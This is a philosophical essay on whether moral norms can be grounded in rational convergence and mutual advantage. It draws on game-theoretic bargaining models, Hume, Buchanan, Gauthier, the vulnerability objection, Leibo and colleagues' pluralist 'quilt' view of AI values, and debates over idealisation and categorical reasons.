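Suppose anyone who hunts hare gets 3, whatever anyone else does. Two people who hunt stag together get 5 each, but someone who hunts stag alone gets 0. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma because nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting stag. There are two equilibria, everybody hunting stag and everybody hunting hare, and everyone prefers the first.

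If people meet partners at random and a fraction *p* of the others hunt stag, a stag hunter can expect 5*p*. This is more than the 3 from hunting hare only if *p* is above 0.6. Where 70 percent already hunt stag, the rest would do better to join them. Where only half do, a stag hunter gets 2.5 on average and would do better to switch to hare. In a society where everyone hunts hare, no one has a reason to switch alone, even if they all know that stag hunting is the idealised optimum.

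A public meeting might get all the hunters to switch to stag on the same morning, if they trust one another to turn up. Nobody in this version of the game has a reason to lie about his plans, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others believe. Choosing partners would also help. If stag hunters can arrange to meet one another half the time and meet people at random otherwise, hunting stag is worthwhile once 20 percent of the population does it. So which optimum a society can reach depends partly on whether its members can meet, trust one another and have some freedom to choose their partners, as well as on what they want.

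### Why equal shares are so common

People dividing a windfall in the simplest experiments split it equally, even though many other divisions are possible. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) describes a game in which two people with identical claims each demand part of a sum of money. If the demands add up to no more than the total, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Rationality alone can't explain the equal split, because two people can reason correctly from expectations that don't match. Jack may demand 90 percent because he expects Jill to demand 10, while Jill demands 75 percent because she expects Jack to demand 25.

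Alexander and Skyrms looked for an explanation in cultural evolution. They simulated a large population in which strangers meet at random and divide ten dimes. Each person always makes the same demand, and demands that earn more than average become more common, as they would if people copied those who did well. They ran the simulation from 100,000 random starting points.

| Where the population ended up | Number of runs |
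|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |
| Some demand 0, others 10 | 0 |

Equal division was the most common result, but more than a third of the runs ended somewhere else. In the second row, two thirds of the population demand 4 and one third demand 6. Those who demand 4 always get it, while those who demand 6 get it two thirds of the time, so both average 4. Like the hare hunters, these people are stuck. They would all average 5 under equal division, but a person who switched to demanding 5 alone would get it only from those who demand 4, and would average 3.33.

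To get out, about 13 percent of the population (1,334 of the people who demand 6, in a population of 10,000) would have to start demanding 5 at the same time. If people occasionally experiment at random, this will eventually happen, and the economist Peyton Young proved that as experiments become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at equal division in the long run. But getting there could take an extremely long time, and Alexander and Skyrms didn't find this explanation compelling.

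They got a much stronger result by having players bargain with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each one bargained with the eight around her and then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better than she had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs, after about sixteen generations on average. The few exceptions all began with fewer than seventeen players who demanded 5.

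Equal division spreads from the edge of a group that practises it. A person who demands 5 and is surrounded by others who do the same gets 40 from her eight neighbours. Someone at the edge who demands 6 can get at most 30, from five neighbours who demand 4, while the people across from him who demand 5 get 35. The players at the edge therefore copy the equal dividers, and the group grows.

When Alexander and Skyrms gave the players new, randomly chosen "neighbours" in every generation, equal division won in only about 68 to 70 percent of runs, even though the players still copied success in the same way. The difference therefore came from stable neighbourhoods, which let players who divide equally deal mostly with one another, much as partner choice helps the stag hunters. How far this applies to real societies depends on how much people deal with their neighbours rather than with strangers.

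Equal division also does well in these models because the players are in identical positions. LaCroix and O'Connor found in *Power by Association* that if people belong to visible groups, unequal conventions can evolve between the groups even when most of their members are otherwise alike.

### Bargainers who learn

In *Strategic Justice* (2019), Peter Vanderschraaf holds that questions of justice arise when there are several optimal conventions and anyone who contributes risks being let down by the others. He thinks norms of fairness then develop through inductive learning, in which people expect others to do what they have mostly done before, and because some solutions stand out. In a passage that Arvan quotes in support of enlightened self-interest realism, Vanderschraaf reports that learners settle on a range of conventions "centered around the egalitarian solution", the division that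 gives everyone equal gains in utility. Equal shares of the good can also become a natural convention, but learners tend to settle on equal gains when the two differ.

A simple case suggests why learners might end up near the middle. Suppose Ann has no idea what Ben will demand, so she treats every share as equally likely. If she demands a share *s*, she will get it with probability 1 − *s*, so her expected share is *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half. The same reasoning leads Ben, who is more cautious, to demand a third. Their first deal then leaves a sixth of the catch unclaimed, and as they learn to divide that sixth, Ann's share should end up somewhere between a half and two thirds. But the result would be different if Ben had grown up expecting everyone to demand 80 percent.

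Another difficulty is that whether gains are equal depends on how we scale each person's utility. If we double all of Ann's utilities, the equal-utility division moves from 0.618 to 0.390, but learners who simply choose the best reply to what others do will behave the same way, since her best reply stays the same. Learning of this kind can therefore lead to equal gains only on a particular scale, such as one where the whole catch is worth 1 to each person. It doesn't show that this is the right scale for comparing how well off people are.

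In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell finds that a dislike of inequality can be an advantage. In this model, two players divide ten units, and each can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Selfish players care only about what they get. Fair-minded players subtract something for inequality, so getting 2.5 while their partner gets 7.5 might be worth only 1.25 to them. Pairs learn by bargaining repeatedly, and each type multiplies according to how many units its players actually get. Fair-minded players take over however few there are at the start, because of which bargains different pairs learn and how fast they learn them. Torsell contrasts this with an earlier model by Kim and Lee, in which a dislike of inequality spread when players could tell their partner's type, but did not reliably spread when they were unsure.

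Other models lead to other rules. Hwang, Lim and colleagues show in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* that equal gains become the long-run norm if people's departures from their best reply have an intentional bias. Without that bias, a different division becomes the norm. For more sophisticated norms that can guide people through a wide range of problems, *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* finds that the utilitarian solution is stable in ways that its rivals are not. Freeborn (2023) finds that learning can also stop too early. Agents who have to invent their own strategies, and who repeat whatever has worked well so far, often stop trying anything new and get stuck in habits that are neither efficient nor fair.

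These results make it less surprising that many societies value fairness. They give much less support to the idea that all societies will arrive at the same fair rules wherever they start.

### Binmore and Gaus on living with many equilibria

In *Natural Justice* (2005) and earlier books, the economist Ken Binmore starts his theory of morality from the folk theorem. He thinks the main function of fairness norms is to help a society settle on one of the many available equilibria without conflict. On his view, people do this by imagining themselves in one another's place, much as if they were choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

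To do this, people have to weigh Ann's gains against Ben's, and Binmore thinks the weights come from a society's own history. He also argues that people will aim for equal weighted gains, because nobody outside the society can enforce the deal. Under a utilitarian deal, whoever came off worse could demand to bargain again. Because their weights differ, one society might give Ann 0.618 of the catch and another 0.390, though both reason about fairness in the same way. Binmore doesn't think there is a further moral fact about which society has the right weights.

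The philosopher Gerald Gaus started from disagreement about values. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he argued that a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason, given their own values, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. This test eliminates many rules, but it usually leaves several that people rank differently, and more reasoning won't reduce them to one. If social practice happens to settle on one of them, Gaus thinks everyone has reason to follow it, including those who would have preferred another.

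In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus also questioned whether a society should aim for the best arrangement it can imagine. He compared the search for justice to a search for the highest peak in rugged country. We can judge arrangements close to our own fairly well but know much less about distant ones. If the nearest peak and the apparent ideal lie in different directions, we have to choose between a fairly certain improvement and a long series of changes that may first make things worse. People with different values will also disagree about which peak is highest.

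Binmore and Gaus therefore both give up the idea that reason leads everyone to one set of rules, but they still rely on a kind of convergence. The members of each society come to accept the same rules and have good reasons to do so.

### Leibo and colleagues on the quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject convergence more broadly in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They are mainly concerned with what values AI systems should follow. They think much of the writing on that question rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would all reach the same correct beliefs and values. Their main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

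They compare this assumption to Euclid's parallel axiom. Geometers who replaced it got other consistent geometries, which describe curved surfaces instead of flat ones. Leibo and colleagues suspect that we can likewise do ethics without the axiom of convergence, and they try to develop an approach that treats disagreement as permanent.

They prefer this approach for several reasons. Some disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think. People also disagree about what counts as a good argument, since some trust experiments and others trust scripture or their elders. Most people can't tell which of their society's rules support cooperation, because neighbours may punish someone just as severely for breaking a pointless rule as for breaking an important one. Finally, anyone who tries to put a single true set of values into practice is likely to coerce people who don't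 share it.

Their alternative image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. Legislators can disagree on nearly everything and still pass laws because they follow the same procedures. Leibo and colleagues would ask the older question "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

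The comparison with geometry shows at most that the axiom is optional, not whether it is true, and Leibo and colleagues agree that we should study convergence empirically instead of assuming it. The disagreements they cite are between real people, who have never had ideal conditions, so a defender of ideal convergence could still hope that the disagreements would eventually disappear. But the defender would need some other reason for that hope, and Smith now admits that his first attempt to give one failed.

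Their objections are weaker against theories that need agreement only on rules. A diverse society holds together because people with different ends accept some of the same procedures, which is roughly how the two villages cooperate at the lake. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes", pointing to widely shared procedural norms and to the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They describe their approach as "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism" rather than relativism, and they regard these norms as historical products that people have good practical reasons to defend. A moral realist of Sterelny and Fraser's kind could accept that description and add that some of the norms are true, because any society that wants lasting cooperation needs something like them.

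They also point out that a society can be stable because people obey rules they dislike out of fear or habit, or because the rules benefit powerful people. A convergence theorist can't count that kind of stability as agreement, so not every stable society would be evidence of moral truth.

### What the good codes have in common

A realist can accept that there are many good codes and reply that most possible codes are still not good. All five rules for dividing the catch give Ann and Ben some of it each and waste none. In the simulations with strangers, 38 populations out of 100,000 ended with demands of 1 and 9, and none ended with 0 and 10. A code that permits murder for fun, or lets people break any promise they like, will not be among the best for any human society.

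On one version of this reply, a moral claim is true if it belongs to every optimal code and false if it belongs to none. Claims that belong to some optimal codes but not others would be neither true nor false. "Do not be cruel" might then be true, while "Ann should get two thirds of the fish" would be neither.

Many local rules can still be binding on this view. Perhaps every good code includes a principle against breaking fair arrangements that neighbours rely on. Together with the villages' agreement, this principle makes it wrong to fish at their lake in spring, though it would be fine at another lake with a different arrangement. Driving on the left is wrong in France for the same sort of reason.

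How much the reply achieves depends on what makes a code optimal. If stability and efficiency were enough, the arrangement that gives the market village 4 and the shrine village 1.5 would qualify. It might also meet Sterelny and Fraser's requirement that nearly everyone have an incentive to keep cooperating, since the shrine village has one. Railton's standard would exclude it, because the total is 5.5 and equal restraint yields 6, but his standard counts everyone's interests equally from the start. The more fairness a theorist builds into the definition of an optimal code, the fewer codes will qualify, and the less their selection will depend on mutual benefit.

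The reply is also weakest on the questions people argue about most. Hardly anyone defends murder for fun, but people disagree about how much the rich owe the poor and how to weigh liberty against equality, and good codes may well differ on these. If Ann comes from a town that follows Nash and Ben from one that follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, both may have learned optimal codes. Neither need be mistaken, and there may be no fact about who should get the disputed 5 percent until they agree.

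## Does cooperation protect those who have little to offer?

Ann and Ben each get some of the fish because both get nothing unless they agree. If Ann could take the whole catch and Ben could do nothing about it, she would gain nothing by bargaining with him.

David Hume accepted this sort of conclusion. In *Of Justice*, he imagines a species that lives among us and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks that we would be obliged, out of humanity, to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

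This follows from Hume's view of justice, that rules about property and promises bind people because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property, and after a shipwreck people may grab whatever keeps them afloat, no matter who owns it. He thinks rules that restrain the stronger side are also useless when it has nothing to fear from the weaker side.

Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals. He says European colonists were tempted to imagine that they stood in the same position toward Native Americans, and abandoned even the restraints of humanity. He also says that men, when united, are everywhere strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but that women usually manage to break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion. A woman's claim to justice then seems to depend on how well women can do this.

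A theorist who derives all of morality from mutual advantage can't even say, as Hume can, that cruelty to the weak violates a duty of humanity.

### When conquest pays

Suppose a strong group gains 4 by trading with a weak one. If it attacked instead, it would lose 2 whatever the outcome and win 10 with probability *p*. Attacking would then gain it 10*p* − 2 on average, which is more than 4 when *p* is above 0.6.

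If *p* is 0.5, conquest is worth only 3 and the strong group prefers to trade. If it then buys better weapons and *p* rises to 0.8, conquest is worth 6. The weak group wants the same things as before and would suffer just as much from an invasion, but the strong group no longer prefers peace on the old terms.

The weak group may be able to prevent the war by offering better terms. Suppose trade is worth 8 in total and the two groups have been splitting it equally.

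| Chance that conquest succeeds | Value of conquest to the strong group | Most the weak group can keep from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 0 |

When *p* is 0.8, a deal that gives the strong group a little over 6 and the weak group the rest leaves both better off than a war would. Most people would call this deal extortion. But if the right rules are those that everyone has reason to accept, given what would happen without them, extortion becomes right as the strong group's weapons improve. More information and better reasoning won't change this as long as the strong group keeps its own interests and knows how strong it is.

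Weak groups can also form alliances to make conquest less worthwhile. If an alliance raises the cost of an attack from 2 to 5, conquest beats an equal split only when *p* is above 0.9. Hume thought justice had spread in a related way, from families to societies and then between societies, as people found more advantage in dealing with one another. Alliances and mutual advantage give some protection to a small nation with useful ports, but not to creatures that can neither trade nor form alliances.

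### Bargains that begin in slavery

The result of a bargain depends on what each side has if the talks fail. Suppose Hugh and Wat would each harvest 5 if they lived apart. Hugh enslaves Wat. After paying his guards, Hugh has 9, and Wat has 1. If they worked together freely, they could harvest 16 in total.

If they bargain from slavery and split the extra 6 equally, Hugh gets 12 and Wat gets 4. If they bargain from what they would have had apart, the extra is also 6, but each gets 8. In the first bargain, Wat goes free and both men are better off than under slavery, but Hugh keeps the 4 that he gained by enslaving Wat.

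The economist James Buchanan thought bargaining had to start from wherever conflict had left people. *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), describes two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing goods, guarding them and raiding the other's, until neither can do better by changing the mix. This "natural distribution" is the only starting point from which they can agree to fight less. Buchanan refused to assume that the two are equals. If one is much stronger, he says, their agreement may be something like a slave contract, in which the weak person works for the strong one and keeps a little more than bare subsistence. Both gain because they put less effort into fighting.

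Buchanan wanted to explain how legal rights could arise, and he said that slavery obviously violates basic norms of fairness. But he also held that reforms need the consent of everyone whose rights they change. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that these views together give slaveowners a veto over abolition unless somebody buys them out, as Britain did in 1833. Meadowcroft finds this morally troubling but allows that it may have been the least bad option if it avoided a war.

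Gauthier pointed out that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and guards. According to Meadowcroft, Buchanan replied that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that a slave with a master nearby had no feasible independent life. On this reasoning, a master could make slavery less coercive by making escape impossible. Meadowcroft would add a right of exit to Buchanan's theory. This right would have freed the slaves, but it does less for someone who can't survive without the people who mistreat her.

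In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects Buchanan's starting point. He requires bargainers to respect a "proviso", adapted from Locke, that forbids bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. Whether someone is better or worse off is judged, roughly, against how they would have done if the other person had not been there. Hugh has 9 instead of 5 only because he reduced Wat from 5 to 1, so he must give up that gain before they bargain. But the proviso doesn't require Hugh to help Wat, because if Wat would have starved alone, Hugh does not worsen his situation by letting him starve.

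The proviso gives people rights before they have agreed on anything. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* notes that rights are the basis of the agreement for Gauthier, whereas Buchanan grounds them in the agreement itself. Critics can therefore object that Gauthier has brought in a moral premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, if contract theorists rely on earlier moral norms, it isn't clear what the agreement adds. But if they put no limits on the starting point, the outcome may be what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage".

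Gauthier answers that rational people would accept the proviso because cooperation without it depends on such things as ideology, entrenched history and unequal technology, and so tends to be unstable. If Wat gets 4 and thinks he should have had 8, he will probably cheat or demand new terms as soon as he can. But this matters to Hugh only if Wat is likely to get the chance. If Hugh can easily keep him weak, he does better by taking 12 than by accepting 8.

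Gauthier also thinks that accepting the proviso is rational only towards people with whom one expects to cooperate profitably. The proviso, defended this way, does not protect people whom the strong would rather rob than trade with. Gauthier would need a moral premise to protect them too.

### Cooperating against outsiders

The crew of a slave ship might share their pay fairly, keep their promises and nurse one another through fevers, all of which would make them better at capturing and selling people.

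Charles Mills and Carole Pateman describe whole societies in similar terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mills argues that whites have had a largely implicit contract to enforce white supremacy, and Pateman argues that men have had one to enforce patriarchy. Under such contracts, members value one another's lives more than outsiders', keep outsiders from power and regard them as intellectually inferior. Both use the idea of a contract to explain and condemn these arrangements.

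The encyclopedia also gives the contractarian reply that excluding women and non-white people is irrational, because they can benefit from cooperation and contribute to it. But excluding them is irrational only if the powerful gain more from cooperating with them than from exploiting them. Suppose three villages would each get 6 by trading freely, but two of them could enslave the third and get 7 each, leaving it with 1. Slavery would reduce the total from 18 to 15, but the two villages with the power to end it would each gain 1 by keeping it.

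In *How Morality as Cooperation Can Help Resolve Moral Disputes*, a draft posted on a philosophy forum, Mark S (2025) tries to exclude such cases by definition. Norms count as "descriptively moral" if they solve cooperation problems within a group, even at outsiders' expense, and as "universally moral" only if they do so "without exploiting others". Mark S reasons that exploiting outsiders creates new cooperation problems between groups, but adds that the theory covers only the means of cooperation, and that a group's goal could be general happiness or the extermination of its enemies.

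Exploiting outsiders wastes opportunities for cooperation when they could trade or fight back. Hume's weak creatures offer few such opportunities, so a ban on exploiting them needs another defence.

### People who cannot contribute

Philosophers call the general problem the vulnerability objection. According to Sugden, Vanderschraaf counts people as vulnerable if they can do nothing themselves to add to the gains from cooperation. Some people with severe disabilities meet this definition. The difficulty is that others may gain nothing by including them. Their inability to sign a contract is not a problem because, as Eggers points out, modern contract theorists have only a hypothetical agreement in mind.

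In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf replies that the objection assumes only contributors can share in the benefits. He later supported this reply with a model in which people repeatedly have the chance to help others at some loss to themselves. To see how such a practice could work, suppose ten villagers nurse one another through illness. Each spell of nursing leaves the nurse worse off by 1 and the patient better off by 6. One villager, Tom, often needs nursing and can never do any. The village's rule is to nurse anyone who is ill, except people who have refused to nurse others when they could.

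A typical villager expects to be ill five times, to nurse the other eight contributors a total of five times, and to nurse Tom twice. She gains 30 and gives up 7, for a net gain of 23. If she refuses to nurse Tom, she saves a little effort but loses all future care. Caring for Tom can therefore be an equilibrium even if nobody is fond of him.

But a rule that left Tom out would be just as stable, and each of the other nine would then be ahead by 25. Sugden, in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that a convention of aiding the vulnerable is not mutually advantageous. He says that for Hume it would create duties of humanity but not of justice. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the claim that a theory of justice as mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable, which a model like Vanderschraaf's refutes, from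 the complaint that it does not *guarantee* their protection. The example answers only the first, because whether Tom gets care depends on which rule his village happened to adopt.

In another reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that disabled people can contribute by building trust. Someone who relies on others for care can put aside the fear of betrayal, which improves the relationship for both sides. That is a real contribution, but it seems to require more understanding than some people with severe cognitive disabilities have. It would also be strange if a patient too frightened to trust her carers had a weaker claim to good care. Eriksson (2024) reviews several replies to the vulnerability objection and concludes that none solves the problem.

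### The long-run cost of oppression

The strong may be wrong about their own interests. Arvan argues that oppression is unstable because the oppressed and their allies eventually make it harmful to their oppressors. But he admits that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from it throughout their lives, and that this raises questions about whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances.

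Suppose a slaveholder gains 2 units a year from slavery and faces a 1 percent chance each year of a revolt in which he would lose 50. Over two hundred years, the chance of at least one revolt is about 87 percent, but he has a 67 percent chance of avoiding one during his own forty years as a slaveholder. Even a family that cared equally about all its generations would gain on average, since its expected loss from revolts is only 0.5 a year. The loss from a revolt would have to be 200 to cancel the gain.

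This reply works best for large groups that can organise, the same groups that benefit from the unrest Railton describes. Conquered peoples can sometimes organise, though they may have to wait centuries, but animals and future generations never can.

### Caring about the weak

People also care about others for their own sake. Gauthier thought that people who live under fair terms of cooperation would come to value their partners as well as the benefits. Concern can extend well beyond these partners, since people love their children and their dogs, and many are upset by cruelty to strangers.

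The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Andrew Cohen's proposal that such affection can give animals moral standing. For example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she grants standing to his dog, Rosko. If she accepts and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Julia Tanner objects that this makes the standing of animals depend on what the contractors happen to care about. A rat that nobody likes would get no standing this way, because no one would bargain for it.

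Care can also make people easier to exploit. Susan Dimock notes that most cultures train women to put others' well-being before their own. If bargainers accept those preferences without question, women may get less because they ask for less.

Affection probably protects more weak people in practice than any bargain does. But if affection is all that makes cruelty to them wrong, cruelty to people nobody loves isn't wrong. The colonists Hume describes abandoned humanity along with justice, which shows how little a conquered people can rely on their conquerors' sympathy.

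### Not knowing where one will stand

People who are strong now may not stay that way. Arvan thinks the future is so uncertain that a prudent person should choose as if behind a veil of ignorance about which of her possible future selves she will become. She might become ill, poor or out of favour, so she has reason to support rules that treat such people well.

Lawrence Becker makes a related case for including disabled people. Many can contribute if others provide suitable help, and for those who can't, he proposes a social insurance scheme that benefits everyone. Suppose the scheme costs each person 100, and becoming severely disabled without it would be as bad as losing 10,000. Joining is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1 percent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that healthy people have less reason than disabled people to pay the same premium, unless nobody knows their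 own condition in advance. An adult with a risk of 0.3 percent would do better to stay out, and would have no reason of this kind to insure people who were born disabled.

Concern for descendants extends the reply somewhat. A king can't be sure that his great-grandchildren will be kings, so he may want decent treatment for commoners. But this argument works only if he already cares about his great-grandchildren, and it gives him no reason to want decent treatment for pigs, since none of his descendants will be one.

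Rawls's veil hides much more, including facts that people already know about themselves. Even so, the rules chosen behind it need not protect animals. Rawls's rules are those that rational agents would choose, and Peter Carruthers, in *Contractualism and Animals*, assumes that no animals are rational agents. On that assumption, nobody choosing the rules has to consider that they might turn out to be an animal.

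A thick veil protects people born disabled, if the choosers think they might be among them. But a healthy adult can ask why she should choose as though she didn't know she was healthy. The usual answer is that she has no right to favour herself, but a theorist who starts from self-interest can't assume that.

### Cooperating with people one never meets

Hofstadter gave the name "superrationality" to the idea that people who reason alike should expect to make the same choice. In 1983 he asked twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by mail, each making one choice to use against all the others. The payoffs were the same as at the lake, but in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

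This reasoning doesn't directly help the weak, because the strong and weak groups are not in identical positions. Caspar Oesterheld extended it in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He argues that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different values. If we decide to take their values into account, that is evidence that they will do the same for ours, although neither side can affect the other. We and they can all then do better by our own values if each of us promotes a compromise between everyone's.

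Applied to conquest, this would mean that the strong group can have reason to spare a victim that cannot repay it. When *p* is 0.8, conquest is worth 2 more to the strong group than trade on the old terms. Suppose a still stronger group somewhere could conquer the strong group, which would then lose 8. Sparing the weak is the better choice if it makes the stronger group more than 25 percentage points likelier to spare the strong group in turn.

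Many decision theorists would reject this calculation because the choice doesn't *cause* the stronger group to do anything. Elster makes the same objection to Hofstadter. A group that is sure nobody stronger exists can also ignore the calculation.

Even if the reasoning is sound, helping others in this way is in the helper's interest only if those others are superrational cooperators too. Hume's weak creatures might qualify, since they can reason. Animals, infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities do not, so they benefit only if some cooperators care about them.

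Future generations may reason as we do, but we already know how many fish our ancestors left us. Leaving more fish for our descendants therefore can't be evidence that our ancestors left more for us, unless we decide as if we didn't yet know how many they left.

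## Does agreement make anything right?

Suppose someone overcame these difficulties, and every fully informed and rational agent would agree that people ought to leave enough fish for their descendants. A convergence theorist wants to conclude that people really ought to do this, whether or not God exists and without any moral facts built into the universe. But the agreement might be only a sign that they ought to, or it might be about what is useful rather than what is right.

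### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro says that pious acts are the ones all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Philosophers now ask a similar question about God and morality. If God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, its wrongness doesn't come from his forbidding it. If cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it, he had no moral reason to forbid it, and it would have been right if he had commanded it.

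Many theists answer that God's commands express his nature, and that a loving God could never command cruelty. Richard Carrier (2025), in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, replies that the same question applies to God's nature. If it is good just because it is God's, then a thoroughly malevolent God would have been good too. If it is good because it is loving, then something other than God's having it makes love good.

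Would ideal agents condemn cruelty because it is wrong, or is it wrong because they would condemn it? If they would condemn it because it is wrong, their agreement is only evidence, like the jewellers' reports about the diamond. If it is wrong because they would condemn it, then even a terrible practice would not be wrong if they accepted it. But if villages cooperated best when each one drowned a child every spring to prove its loyalty, and fully rational villagers would accept this, most people would say that drowning the children was still wrong.

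A convergence theorist will probably reply that rational villagers would never accept drowning children. That may be true, but if he is sure of it only because drowning children is so obviously wrong, he is using the wrongness to predict the agreement, when his theory says the agreement explains the wrongness.

He can give a better answer, because ideal agents can have non-moral reasons to agree, such as love for their children or fear of being the next victim. Their agreement needn't be arbitrary, as a command without a reason would be. But Pinker said that if God has reasons for his commands, we can appeal to those reasons directly, and the same seems to hold here. If the drowning is wrong because of what it does to the child and her parents, it isn't clear what the agreement adds.

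Agreement may add something where people's reasons differ. Neither village gives any weight to the other's reason for keeping the closed season, so the rule is justifiable to both only because each has its own reason to accept it. An actual agreement can also make an act wrong that wasn't wrong before, such as fishing in April once the villages have agreed to close the lake then rather than in May. But this holds only if people ought to keep their agreements, and the villages can't create that obligation just by agreeing to it.

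A hypothetical agreement has even less force by itself. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. If Ann would have sold Ben her boat cheaply last week, but he never asked, he has no claim to it today.

### Why idealise?

Most convergence theorists appeal to what people would agree on if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch, a robust realist, asks what could justify idealising people in this way.

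He compares it with reading a watch. We charge the battery first because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, informing people and calming them down makes sense if we want them to discover what is right, but much less sense if nothing is right until they agree.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reviews Enoch's replies to several other defences of idealised views. One defence is that these views give more believable verdicts than views that rely on people's actual desires. Enoch thinks a theory needs more than this to recommend it, since we could in principle construct many theories that give the same verdicts. Another defence is that idealising fits how people think about hard choices. For example, *On the limits of idealized values* mentions that we often ask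 what we would think if some emotion weren't blinding us. Enoch answers that people ask this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth to find. He admits that his objection doesn't work against someone who openly proposes to *revise* ordinary moral thought by giving up that belief. Sobel notes that many defenders of idealised views, including Railton, had presented them in this spirit.

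Sobel also offers his own reply, about what is good for a single person. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are badly matched. In a sense she doesn't want *this* marriage, only the one she imagines. With full information, she would desire things as they really are. Sobel compares this with finding out which ice cream someone likes best. We might ask her to rinse her mouth between flavours and taste them in different orders, so that traces of toothpaste don't spoil the first one. These precautions make sense even though there is no correct favourite apart from what she likes.

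Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, continued to press the objection, but Sobel's reply seems good when the question is what benefits one person. It helps less with right and wrong, which Sobel was not discussing. His reply explains why Firth gave his ideal observer knowledge and a vivid imagination, since both give a more accurate picture of what an act would do. But Firth also took away personal affection. A mother who loves her own son more than a stranger's needn't be mistaken about what either boy is like, so removing her love doesn't make her picture of them more accurate. If Firth removed affection because morality ought to be impartial, he was relying on a moral claim that the observer was supposed to explain.

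Gauthier can avoid this difficulty at first because his bargainers keep their affections and interests. He faces it again with his proviso, which stops them from bargaining with what they gained by harming one another.

### Reasons that bind everyone

Even if we could settle on the right ideal conditions, some people might not care what anyone would agree to under them. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that ordinary moral claims are meant to describe facts that give people reasons to act, whatever those people want. Such facts would be unlike anything else we know of, and Mackie concluded that there are none. Joyce agrees that morality requires reasons of this kind, called categorical reasons. If a thief says he doesn't care about other people's property, we still say he shouldn't have stolen it.

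Mackie and Joyce can accept everything a convergence theorist says about the benefits of cooperation and still deny that there are moral facts, because reasons to cooperate seem to depend on what people want.

Philippa Foot denied that morality needs categorical reasons. *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) challenges the widespread belief that Kant at least established that moral judgements can't be hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they have certain desires or interests. Her argument is clearest in a slightly earlier paper, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, which separates two possible meanings of "categorical".

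It might describe how we use the word "should". If we tell a man he should take a certain course to get a job, and he says he no longer wants the job, we withdraw the advice. We don't withdraw moral claims in this way, as Joyce's thief shows, but we don't withdraw club rules either. In Foot's example, a club secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room. The rule still applies to the member even though he is resigning tomorrow and would enjoy the scandal.

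"Categorical" might also mean that a moral "should" gives everyone a reason to act. Foot replies that if a "should" that ignores people's desires always gives them a reason, then anyone can create reasons by making up silly rules. If it doesn't always, someone has to explain why it does in morality but not in etiquette. Saying that moral considerations "just do" give reasons doesn't explain it, since someone devoted to etiquette could say the same. Foot even thinks that "One ought to be moral" makes no sense on its own. If "ought" means "morally ought", the sentence is trivial, and if it refers to prudence or etiquette, the sentence doesn't mean what Kant's followers want it to mean.

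Kant thought that people who act only on their desires can at best do the right thing by luck. Foot blames this on his belief that all such desires aim at the agent's own pleasure. But a man may want to help others more than he wants anything else, or he may want to live in good faith with his neighbours and so not cheat them even when nobody would find out. Hauptli (2013), in notes on *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, adds that Foot traces the apparently superior force of moral demands to the way people learn them. She answered those who feared that morality would collapse without categorical reasons by citing the besieged citizens of Leningrad, who relied on one another's devotion to the city and weren't troubled that this devotion was contingent.

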